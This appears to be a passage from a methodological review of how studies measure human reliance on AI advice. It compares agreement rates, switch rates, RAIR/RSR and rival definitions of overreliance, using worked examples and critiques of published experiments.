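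In practice, initial agreement varies between people because some are better at the task, and over twenty trials chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 10 points. If it varies by that much and is unrelated to switching, the standard deviation of the agreement rate grows from 6.5 to about 8.9 points. The difference between the groups is still 2.6 points, so d falls to 0.29 and η² falls by nearly half, from 0.038 to 0.021. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, η² was 0.036 for agreement and 0.061 for switching, a similar ratio.

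Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. Before participants received feedback, raising the model's stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased agreement by 2.9 percentage points and switching by 5.5 in the groups whose model was right on 55% of dates. The ratio of these increases suggests that participants initially disagreed with the model on about 53% of trials. That is close to the 50% expected if errors were independent, since participants working alone were right on about 54% of dates. Cohen's d was 0.17 for both measures, as expected if they differed only in scale, but these estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from almost zero to 0.34.

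After feedback, the effect of the model's observed accuracy was d = 0.35 on agreement and d = 0.75 on switching. Random variation in initial agreement probably doesn't explain all of this gap. To shrink the effect on agreement that much in the example above, initial agreement would need a standard deviation of about 20 points, twice what chance produces over twenty trials. The groups may also have differed in initial agreement. Or switching may have risen most among people who seldom disagreed with the model, whose extra switches would barely change their agreement rates.

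A subgroup in Yin and colleagues' first experiment shows how a shift in initial agreement can hide a change in reliance. The subgroup was 71 people who could earn bonuses, had been told the model was 60% accurate, and had themselves scored between 60% and the model's observed accuracy of 80% in the first half. After feedback, their switch rate rose by 11 percentage points but their agreement rate by only half a point. People selected for a good first half have usually had some luck, so they tend to do worse in the second. Their initial agreement with a fairly accurate model would then fall, which could cancel most of the increase in agreement from extra switching.

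### Advice from several AIs

When participants have more than one adviser, researchers have to decide what counts as the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba showed 260 people predictions from one, three or five AIs and defined reliance as following the majority. Each participant made 50 predictions in one of three tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted a second date.

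Adding AIs had little effect on reliance. The only significant difference was in the reoffending task, where agreement rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five. The switch rate also rose, from 33% to 40%, but not significantly. Because agreement only measures whether the final answer matches the majority, Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that reliance did not increase.

The agreement and switch rates imply that initial agreement was about 70% with one AI and 75% with five. If it had been 70% in both groups, the extra switching would have accounted for only two of the five points by which final agreement rose. The other three would come from matches before the advice, perhaps because a majority of five models tends to be right more often than a single model. But the switch rates don't rule out greater reliance on five AIs. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the seven-point difference in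 switch rates has a standard error of about seven points.

The results differ much more between cases where the AIs agreed and those where they didn't. The table shows panels of three. Its last column gives the initial agreement implied by the other two figures. This value is approximate because both figures are averages of individual rates.

| Task | Panel | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Implied initial agreement |
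|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| Income | Divided | 73% | 44% | 52% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 91% | 56% | 80% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 70% | 28% | 58% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 93% | 63% | 81% |
| Dating | Divided | 67% | 35% | 49% |

Agreement with the majority was 21 to 26 points higher when the panel was unanimous, but the gap was about as large in participants' initial answers, before they saw any advice. Cases on which three models agree are often easy for people too. The agreement rates would therefore suggest a large effect of consensus even if everyone had ignored the AIs. The switch rates are better evidence, and they were 28 to 40 points higher when the panel was unanimous.

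With five AIs, a single dissenter lowered the switch rate from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The drop in the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. When the panel split three to two, participants joined the majority on only 21% to 30% of disagreements.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same tendency in teams that answered questions with help from two AI agents. Teams switched more readily when the agents agreed. The agents agreed in 55% of 682 cases, and the teams' final answers in those cases were all correct.

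It is harder to tell why people switch more under consensus. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute it to a mixture of social pressure and sensible use of majority opinion. But consensus depended on the case and was not randomly assigned, and unanimous panels were more often right, so some of the extra switching may be a response to better advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that the cases themselves also matter. Participants who saw only its AI's combined recommendation overrode wrong advice on about 46% of trials when the hidden predictions behind it conflicted, compared with 37.5% when those predictions agreed. The AI was equally accurate on both kinds of case, so something else about them must have prompted the extra overrides.

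### Few disagreements and undefined rates

The switch rate discards much of the data. In a twenty-trial study, someone like the invented participant would disagree with the aid about five times. If their true switch rate were 42%, an estimate based on five disagreements would have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

In shorter studies, each person's switch rate is calculated from fewer disagreements. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people two batches of six multiple-choice logic questions, with AI advice that was right on four questions in each batch. Average agreement was 66.5% and the average switch rate was 45.3%, which implies three or four initial disagreements per person in each batch. Someone with three disagreements can only have a switch rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In the first batch, individual switch rates had standard deviations of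 28 to 32 percentage points, depending on the group, compared with 18 to 24 points for agreement.

Anyone who never initially disagrees with the aid has no switch rate, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. In six trials with a 26% chance of disagreement on each, this would happen to about 16% of people. In twenty trials at the same rate it would almost never happen, but if the person and the aid were each right 95% of the time, about 14% of people would still have no disagreements.

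Researchers can leave out people who never disagreed with the aid, but these people are unlikely to be a random selection. With a good aid, they tend to be the most skilled, so the remaining average describes a less skilled group. Counting their switch rate as zero is worse, because it treats a lack of opportunity as a refusal. If 14% of a group never disagreed and everyone else switched 42% of the time, the average would fall to 36%. Berger and colleagues used a rule of this kind for some studies without initial answers, setting the acceptance rate for a case to zero if everyone in a separate control group had agreed with the AI on it.

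### Pooled counts and averages of personal rates

A group's switch rate can be calculated in two ways. One is to pool the trials and divide the total number of switches by the total number of disagreements. The other is to calculate a rate for each person and then take the mean, as Yin and colleagues did. The results differ when people's switch rates are correlated with how often they disagree.

Suppose the invented participant, a beginner and an expert each judge 100 cases with the same 90%-accurate aid. Alone, the beginner is right 55% of the time and the expert 95%. If their errors are independent of the aid's, the beginner disagrees with the aid on 46 trials and the expert on 14.

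| Person | Disagreements | Switches | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 46 | 37 | 80% |
| Invented participant | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| Expert | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| All three, pooled | 86 | 49 | 57% |
| All three, averaged | | | 43% |

The pooled rate is higher because more than half of the disagreements belong to the beginner, who usually switches. The choice of method can reverse a comparison between groups. If each member of another group of three switched on exactly half of their disagreements, that group's rate would be 50% by either method. The first group would look more reliant than the second with pooling but less reliant with averaging.

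Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A hospital needs the pooled rate to find out how often its software changes a doctor's mind when the two disagree, while the average is the right figure for a psychologist studying how people typically respond to being contradicted.

Less skilled people could also switch less often, rather than more. He et al. found that people who overestimated their score switched on 32% of disagreements in the first batch, while those who judged it accurately switched on 53%. If overconfident people also disagreed with the aid more often, the pooled rate would be lower than the average of individual rates.

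Medical statisticians have the same problem in trials that randomise whole clusters of patients, such as hospitals or clinics. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* distinguishes an effect that weights every patient equally from one that weights every cluster equally. For a switch rate, each participant is a cluster and each disagreement is a member. Statisticians call cluster size informative when outcomes depend on it. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* notes that clusters without any observed members contribute to neither kind of estimate. Therefore, neither pooling nor averaging gives any information about people who never disagreed.

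Pooling also makes it easy to overstate precision. If 100 people disagree with an aid five times each and switch 42% of the time, treating the 500 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. But some people switch readily and others hardly ever do, so decisions by the same person are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points.

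### Regression on the disagreement trials

Many researchers avoid calculating a separate rate for each person and instead fit a mixed-effects logistic regression to the disagreement trials. Each trial is either a switch or not, and the model predicts the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching:

log odds of a switch = baseline + effect of the condition + person's tendency + case's tendency

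The last two terms are random effects, which allow the tendency to switch to vary between people and between cases. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve, so it pulls extreme estimates based on very few trials toward the average. For example, it estimates that a person who switched on their only disagreement is slightly more willing to switch than average, rather than giving them a switch rate of 100%.

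Spillner and colleagues used this method in a study of 283 people, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which facts about the student influenced it, shown as highlighting in a table, a bar chart or a written text. Participants switched on 42.9% of disagreements. The statistical model included random effects for participants and tasks, and left out trials on which the AI agreed with the first answer.

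The paper reports that people who saw the text were 6.5 times as likely to switch as people who saw no explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. For someone with no experience of AI, the model's baseline odds of switching are 0.574, a probability of 36%. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 gives a probability of 79%, which is a little more than twice as high. The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to almost 22. For people who had used AI before, the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

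*The explanation makes sense* also used models with random effects for both participants and articles. Its 124 participants labelled three articles each, so nobody could disagree with the AI more than three times. A model can still estimate an overall effect with so few trials per person, but it gives very little information about any one person's tendency to switch.

Analysts who use mixed models must still choose between pooling and averaging. These models normally assume that a person's tendency to switch is unrelated to their number of disagreements, which is untrue of the beginner and the expert in the example. *Estimands in cluster trials* warns that mixed models can give biased estimates when cluster size is informative. To estimate the pooled effect, *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* recommends a regression that weights every observation equally, with standard errors adjusted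 for clustering. Weighting each person equally instead gives the effect on the average of personal rates.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* analysed one trial in several ways and obtained odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83. The highest, which weighted patients equally, was statistically significant, but the lowest, which weighted clusters equally, was not. Weighting doesn't account for the entire gap, because the two estimates also differed in whether they described the effect within a cluster or across the whole population.

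## Switches to wrong answers and the rival definitions of overreliance

The switch rate counts good and bad switches alike. The invented participant switched to the aid's answer 11 times, which corrected nine mistakes and replaced two right answers with wrong ones. Researchers usually call the harmful kind of following overreliance, but they disagree about which trials to count and what to divide the count by.

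The switch-to-wrong rate is how often the person adopts the aid's answer when their own first answer was right and the aid's was wrong. The invented participant did this on 2 of 8 such trials, or 25%. Other definitions of overreliance give very different figures for the same behaviour. The last column of the table shows someone who responds to advice exactly as the participant does, but whose aid is right on only 70 trials.

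| Trials counted | Divided by | Invented participant | Person who ignores the aid | Same habits, weaker aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches wrong advice | All trials with wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Right answer given up for the aid's wrong one | Trials where only the person was first right | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Right answer given up for the aid's wrong one | All initial disagreements | 2 of 26 (8%) | 0 of 26 (0%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
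| Right answer given up for the aid's wrong one | All trials | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |

A paper could therefore report this participant's overreliance as anything from 2% to 40%. The 40% includes the two mistakes that the participant and the aid shared from the start.

The last two rows depend heavily on the aid's accuracy. With the weaker aid, they rise from 8% to 16% and from 2% to 6%, because the person has more opportunities to be misled. Their maximum values are also low, since someone who adopted every recommendation in the running example would score only 31% in the third row and 8% in the fourth. These figures show how often a particular person and aid lose right answers together, but they are weak evidence of how the person responds to bad advice.

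### Agreement with wrong advice

In a two-option task, agreement with wrong advice depends on the person's skill as well as their response to the aid. Let *r* be the share of wrong-advice trials that the person gets right alone, and *s* the switch-to-wrong rate. If nobody abandons a mistake that the aid has confirmed:

agreement with wrong advice = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*

For the invented participant, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%.

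| Right alone when the aid is wrong | Switch-to-wrong rate 0% | Switch-to-wrong rate 25% | Switch-to-wrong rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 5% | 28.8% | 52.5% |

Someone who guesses and never looks at the aid scores 50%. An expert who gives up half of their right answers when the aid contradicts them scores 52.5%, so the two look almost equally overreliant. Training that improved people's unaided judgement would also lower their scores, even if they remained just as easy to mislead.

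Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used this definition in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The researchers hoped these obstacles, which they call cognitive forcing functions, would make people think harder about the advice.

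When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose to remove the same ingredient as the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced the obstacles. The AI didn't necessarily mislead people in all of these cases, because some would probably have made the same mistake without it. Participants who answered the same questions without any AI were right only 49% of the time, and the AI's wrong suggestion was the ingredient with the second-most carbohydrates, which is an easy mistake to make. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often the unaided group chose that ingredient.

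Their other results limit how much of the 64% could be coincidence. Participants who saw the suggestion immediately gave the right answer 8% of the time and a wrong answer different from the AI's 27% of the time. If the advice only moved people towards the AI's answer, those other wrong answers must have been at least as common without it. Since 51% of unaided answers were wrong, at most 24% could have matched the AI's mistake. On that assumption, at least 40 of the 64 percentage points came from the advice.

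The difference between the designs is easier to interpret because Buçinca and colleagues assigned them at random, so the obstacles probably did reduce the AI's influence. It is less clear whether they did so by making people think harder. Someone who never clicked the button would have seen no advice, but would still count as overreliant if their own mistake matched the AI's.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. Participants had to choose an ingredient to remove and a replacement for it. If both choices must match the AI's, overreliance was 30% without the obstacles and 26% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

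Researchers sometimes use the same definition even when they have recorded initial answers. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to predict whether adults earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases. To measure overreliance, the researchers divided the number of wrong final answers in cases with wrong advice by the total number of such cases. They noted that others use "more stringent criteria", counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

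That choice affects one of their main results, that people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy had higher overreliance (a correlation of 0.34). Someone who makes many initial mistakes and rarely doubts them will have poorly calibrated confidence. Their mistakes on cases with wrong advice also count as overreliance, even if they ignore the AI, so the correlation could partly reflect low skill. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate analysis of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Final answers in those cases were wrong more often when people had been confident in a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one.

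### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the term "over-reliance" only for cases where people give up a right answer for wrong advice. They incorrectly write that Buçinca and colleagues measure it the same way. Buçinca's definition does not use an initial answer, and only one of the five designs with an AI recorded one.

Because they exclude trials on which the aid confirms the person's answer, Schemmer and colleagues are left with two kinds of disagreement in a two-option task. They calculate a separate rate for each:

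relative AI reliance (RAIR) = mistakes corrected by taking the aid's answer ÷ trials where the person was first wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ trials where the person was first right and the aid wrong

The invented participant has a RAIR of 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, and an RSR of 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. With two options, RSR is 100% minus the switch-to-wrong rate.

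Neither rate means much alone, because someone who ignores the aid has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, and someone who always follows it has the reverse. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two rates add up to 100%. The participant's rates add up to 125%, because they accepted right advice on half of the relevant trials (a RAIR of 50%) and rejected wrong advice on three quarters (an RSR of 75%).

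Schemmer and colleagues used the two rates to test whether explanations help people use advice. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 199, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews. The control group saw only the AI's verdict on whether a review was fake or genuine. The other group also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
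|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Switch-to-wrong rate | 28.13% | 30.55% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

Participants in the control group switched on 30% of the disagreements where the AI was right (their RAIR) and 28% of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their RSR of 72% therefore mostly reflects a general reluctance to switch, although the paper interprets it as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

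Explanations raised RAIR by about nine points (borderline significant, p = 0.05) and had no detectable effect on RSR (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR fell by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points for the difference, so the true fall could have been considerably larger.

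Accuracy provides better evidence that the explanations helped. After advice, it fell by 1.6 points in the control group and rose by 2.5 points in the explanation group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). However, people who are barely better than chance at a task may use explanations differently from experts.

The study also shows that trust can change both rates without improving judgement. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of both good and bad advice. The explanations did not affect trust.

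*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports a similar pattern among doctors, who each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients and rated their trust in a simulated AI after every case. Doctors who had just reported high trust accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors who had just reported low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

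These figures cover only cases where the doctor first disagreed with the AI, so shared mistakes can't inflate them. But with four possible diagnoses, some doctors who accepted a misdiagnosis had started with a different wrong answer, so not every switch to a misdiagnosis replaced a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled decisions from all the doctors. Trusting doctors contribute more of the high-trust decisions, so the gap may partly reflect differences between doctors rather than changes in how the same doctor decides as trust rises.

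### From the two rates to accuracy

RAIR and RSR don't show whether a person with an aid does better than the aid alone. For that, a researcher also needs the number of trials behind each rate. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating the aid, provided that people keep the answers it confirms:

RSR × trials where only the person was first right > (1 − RAIR) × trials where only the aid was right

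The left side counts the right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice, and the right side counts the mistakes that the person keeps despite right advice. The invented participant keeps six such right answers and nine such mistakes, and so finishes three points below the aid's 90%. The participant falls short despite having a higher RSR (75%) than RAIR (50%), because RAIR applies to more than twice as many trials.

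Some researchers combine the two kinds of disagreement into one figure, accuracy with initial disagreement, which is the share of initial disagreements on which the final answer is right. The participant ends up right on 9 + 6 = 15 of the 26 disagreements, or 58%. This is also the average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of trials behind each.

| Behaviour on the 26 disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy with initial disagreement |
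|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 0% | 100% | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Invented participant | 50% | 75% | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Always takes the aid's answer | 100% | 0% | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The participant distinguishes good advice from bad but, because the aid is so accurate, scores lower than someone who accepts everything. Accuracy with initial disagreement is therefore useful for judging results, but a high score does not show that people can recognise the aid's mistakes.

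When the aid is good, small counts are an even bigger problem for RSR than for the switch rate. In a twenty-trial study with a 90%-accurate aid, each person would see only two wrong recommendations. Showing people more wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, makes RSR easier to estimate, but it may also make them more cautious than they would be with the same AI in ordinary use.

### Three classifications of the same behaviour

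Raees and Papangelis group the definitions in their review into three views. The traditional view considers only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and the dominance view comes from a 2023 paper by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to measure how far technology dominates its users, for better or worse.

The table applies each view to the eight patterns of a two-stage trial. Each pattern marks the initial answer, the advice and the final answer, in that order, as right (R) or wrong (W). The second column shows how often the invented participant produced each pattern.

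| Pattern | Trials | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R | 72 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial reliance |
| R R W | 0 | Under-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental under-reliance |
| R W R | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| R W W | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
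| W R R | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| W R W | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| W W R | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Excluded | Beneficial under-reliance |
| W W W | 2 | Over-reliance | Excluded | Detrimental reliance |

The participant has four trials of overreliance on the traditional view and two on the appropriateness view, where it is also called "incorrect AI reliance". On the dominance view there are eleven, because every switch to the aid's answer counts, including the nine that corrected a mistake. Overreliance in this last sense is often good, so a reader who knows only one of the other views could easily misunderstand a paper that uses the dominance view.

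On the traditional view, every right final answer is appropriate reliance and every wrong one is either overreliance or underreliance. In a two-option task, the share of appropriate reliance therefore equals final accuracy, which is 87% for the participant. Someone who never looked at the aid would still be credited with 80% appropriate reliance.

The appropriateness view avoids this by discarding 74 of the participant's 100 trials, in all of which the final answer matched the initial one. The dominance view keeps these trials and gives every pattern its own label. Unlike the traditional view, it separates mistakes that the aid caused (R W W) from those it only confirmed (W W W). It also covers cases in which people abandon a right answer after the aid confirms it, as some of the orthopaedists in the spinal X-ray study did.

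Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in the earlier papers. They also counted how many papers report each measure:

| Measure | Papers (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
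| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |

The review counts eight papers for the switch rate in its text but lists only seven. The way it selected papers probably makes RAIR and RSR look more common than they are in the field as a whole.

The 13 papers that report overreliance don't all measure the same thing. An appendix to the review defines overreliance as right answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. For the invented participant, that is the 2 of 26 in the earlier table. But Buçinca and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, both among the 13, divide by all wrong advice. An average of overreliance across these papers would have no clear meaning.

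The underreliance rate also depends on the formula. The participant kept nine wrong answers despite right advice. Those nine are 10% of all trials with right advice (the formula of Ma and colleagues), 35% of initial disagreements (the review's formula), and 50% of the trials where the advice could have corrected a mistake (100% minus RAIR).

Some researchers give overreliance a different meaning again and compare how often people follow advice with how often an ideally rational person would.

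### Mistakes that the person and the aid share

The main objection to the switch-to-wrong rate is that it ignores cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the aid. If a doctor and the software both miss a fracture, the patient is just as badly off whether the doctor missed it before or after seeing the software's advice. The traditional view counts such cases as overreliance because people should reject wrong advice, whatever they first thought.

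Defenders of the narrower measure can reply that the aid did not cause this harm, so teaching people to resist bad advice would not prevent it. Even if the invented participant never switched away from a right answer, the two shared mistakes would remain. Preventing them would require better unaided judgement or a better aid.

This reply holds only if the person would have submitted the same answer without the aid. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might skip a second look at the scan because the software agrees. The aid would then have contributed to the mistake even though the doctor never switched. Researchers could test for this with a control group that gets a second chance to answer without advice. If that group corrected more of its mistakes than people whose mistakes the aid had confirmed, the difference would be harm that the switch-to-wrong rate misses.

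Shared mistakes also matter when an organisation chooses between aids, because an aid that makes the same errors as its users can't correct those errors, even if it rarely misleads anyone. Agreement with wrong advice combines shared mistakes with switches to wrong answers, so the organisation would learn more from separate counts.

### How the mix of cases changes RAIR and RSR

If people's habits stay fixed, making the aid less accurate does not change RAIR or RSR. Both can still change a great deal with the kinds of cases people see and the kinds of mistakes the aid makes.

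*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested this with 46 people in the United Kingdom, who decided from a list of symptoms whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue. Each person diagnosed 60 cases with each of two versions of an AI tool. The researchers trained one version on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About nine in ten of the other version's training cases were dengue, so it suggested dengue far too often. The researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each version, so both were 50% accurate in the experiment.

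| | Balanced version | Dengue-heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Average RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| Average RSR | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy version, participants corrected their mistakes much less often (a lower RAIR) and kept right answers somewhat more often. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper suggests that people noticed the tool's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right.

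Caution alone can't explain the pattern. If people had switched less often regardless of the quality of the advice, the two rates would still add up to at least 100%. With the dengue-heavy version they add up to 87%. Participants corrected 12% of their mistakes when the advice was right, but gave up 25% of their right answers when it was wrong. Because there were three options, some of those lost answers may have gone to the third disease rather than the AI's suggestion. Even so, the higher RSR isn't good evidence that people had become better at spotting bad advice.

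Base rates, the frequencies of each disease in the population, offer another reason for the low RAIR. The researchers told participants that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Someone who believed this had good reason to doubt a tool that kept suggesting dengue. But many of the patients shown with the dengue-heavy version did have dengue, and each correct dengue diagnosis a participant rejected lowered their RAIR.

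An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone who disagrees with the tool accepts 60% of its suggestions of a cold or influenza and 20% of its suggestions of dengue, whether the suggestions are right or wrong. Suppose also that the person never switches to a third disease.

| Share of disagreements where the tool suggests dengue | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 52% | 48% |
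| Four in five | 28% | 72% |

This person's attitude to each diagnosis is the same in both rows, and they never distinguish right advice from wrong. Yet RAIR falls by 24 points and RSR rises by 24 because the tool suggests dengue more often. These changes are in the same direction as those in the experiment, but participants may also have lost faith in the tool, as the paper suggests. Separate rates for each suggested disease would help to distinguish the two explanations. A general loss of faith should make people less willing to accept suggestions of a cold or influenza too, whereas doubts about a rare disease should mainly affect how they respond to suggestions of dengue.

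## Decisions with more than two options

With two options, if a person and an aid are both wrong, they must have given the same answer. In a two-option melanoma task described in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists and an AI were both wrong on about 8% of 94 images, and the dermatologists kept their answer 99% of the time in those cases.

With three or more options, a person's first answer and the advice they receive can both be wrong and still differ. A doctor might then switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, or reject both and choose a third.

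### Initial agreement with *K* options

If there are *K* options, *K* − 1 of them are wrong. Suppose the person's errors and the aid's are independent, and each party's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. When both are wrong, they then choose the same option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), so:

initial agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*K* − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression for the agreement expected by chance between two language models on multiple-choice questions. With two options, it reduces to the earlier formula. Someone who guesses among *K* options matches any aid on one trial in *K*.

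On a hard task, the person might be right on 50% of trials and the aid on 60%, with both right on 30% and both wrong on 20%. With two options, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so initial agreement is 50%. With five options, they give the same answer on only a quarter of the trials where both are wrong, so initial agreement is 35%.

| Options | Initial agreement | Initial disagreement | Share of disagreements where neither is right |
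|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 65% | 23% |
| 16 | 31% | 69% | 27% |

In the five-option row, the person and the aid disagree on 65% of trials. They give different wrong answers on 15% of all trials, which is 23% of the trials on which they disagree.

Extra options reduce coincidental agreement much less when both the person and the aid are accurate. Most of the agreement then comes from both being right, which adding wrong options doesn't reduce. For the invented participant, who is initially right on 80% of trials and has an aid that is right on 90%, having five options instead of two would lower initial agreement only from 74% to 72.5%.

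In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors sort 100 images into two diseases or neither. Without AI help, the doctors were right on 64% of readings, and the AI was right on 95% of images. The formula therefore gives 61.8% agreement, very close to the actual 61.6%. This supports the assumption that errors are independent, but it hardly tests whether mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The AI made so few mistakes that, with independent errors, agreement would have been between 61% and 63% however those mistakes were spread.

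### Tempting wrong answers

People choose some wrong options more often than others, and language models can favor the same ones. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined language models' mistakes on questions with three wrong options. When the models had to pick a letter, 52% of the smallest model's mistakes and 59% of the largest model's were the wrong answer that students chose most often. If the mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, the figure would be 33%.

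The formula can allow for this by using *m*, the probability that two wrong answers match, in place of 1/(*K* − 1). If the person and the aid in the five-option example each make 60% of their mistakes on the same tempting option and spread the rest evenly over the other three, *m* is 0.6² + 3 × (0.4 ÷ 3)², or about 0.41, and initial agreement rises from 35% to 38%. If all their mistakes fell on the tempting option, agreement would be 50%, as if the task had only two options. If they never chose the same wrong option, it would be 30%.

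Both parties can also err on the same cases without choosing the same wrong option. If the share of trials on which both are right is higher by *c* than independence predicts, initial agreement rises by *c*(1 + *m*), where *m* is the probability that two wrong answers match. The rise is 1.25*c* with five options and evenly spread mistakes, compared with 2*c* with two options.

*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement far above what the formula predicts. Trainees in two Korean hospitals examined patients with suspicious skin growths and then consulted an algorithm that could name 178 skin diseases. The trainees' leading diagnosis was right in 46.5% of 144 cases before they consulted the algorithm, and the algorithm's leading diagnosis was right in 53.5%. The formula predicts 25% agreement, almost all of it from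 cases where both are right. The reported agreement is 42%. If that figure describes the trainees' diagnoses before the advice, easy cases and common confusions together added about 17 points. Few of the 178 diseases are plausible for any one growth, so the effective number of options was also much smaller than 178.

### What right-or-wrong coding hides

Many researchers record only whether each answer was right, which counts two different mistakes as agreement. Goel and colleagues raise this objection to error consistency, the version of kappa that corrects for accuracy. Two models that were always wrong, but never gave the same wrong answer to a question, would get a perfect score. In the five-option example, the person and the aid are both right or both wrong on 50% of trials, but they give the same answer on only 35%.

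The same coding also hides some of what people do after seeing advice. Suppose the invented participant completes 100 trials of the five-option task, with these results:

| Before the advice | Trials | Keeps the first answer | Takes the aid's answer | Moves to another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 30 | – | 0 |
| Same wrong answer | 5 | 5 | – | 0 |
| Only the aid right | 30 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
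| Only the person right | 20 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Different wrong answers | 15 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| All trials | 100 | 65 | 29 | 6 |

The switch rate counts all 65 disagreements and is 29 ÷ 65, or 45%. RAIR is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, and RSR is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Both exclude the last group of 15 trials because each requires either the participant or the aid to have been right, so nine of the participant's 29 switches affect neither rate. Right-or-wrong coding does not distinguish those nine trials from trials on which the participant ignored the aid and stayed wrong.

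Some relationships between measures also break down:

- RSR is no longer 100% minus the switch-to-wrong rate. The switch-to-wrong rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, but RSR is 70%, because the participant once gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the aid had not suggested.
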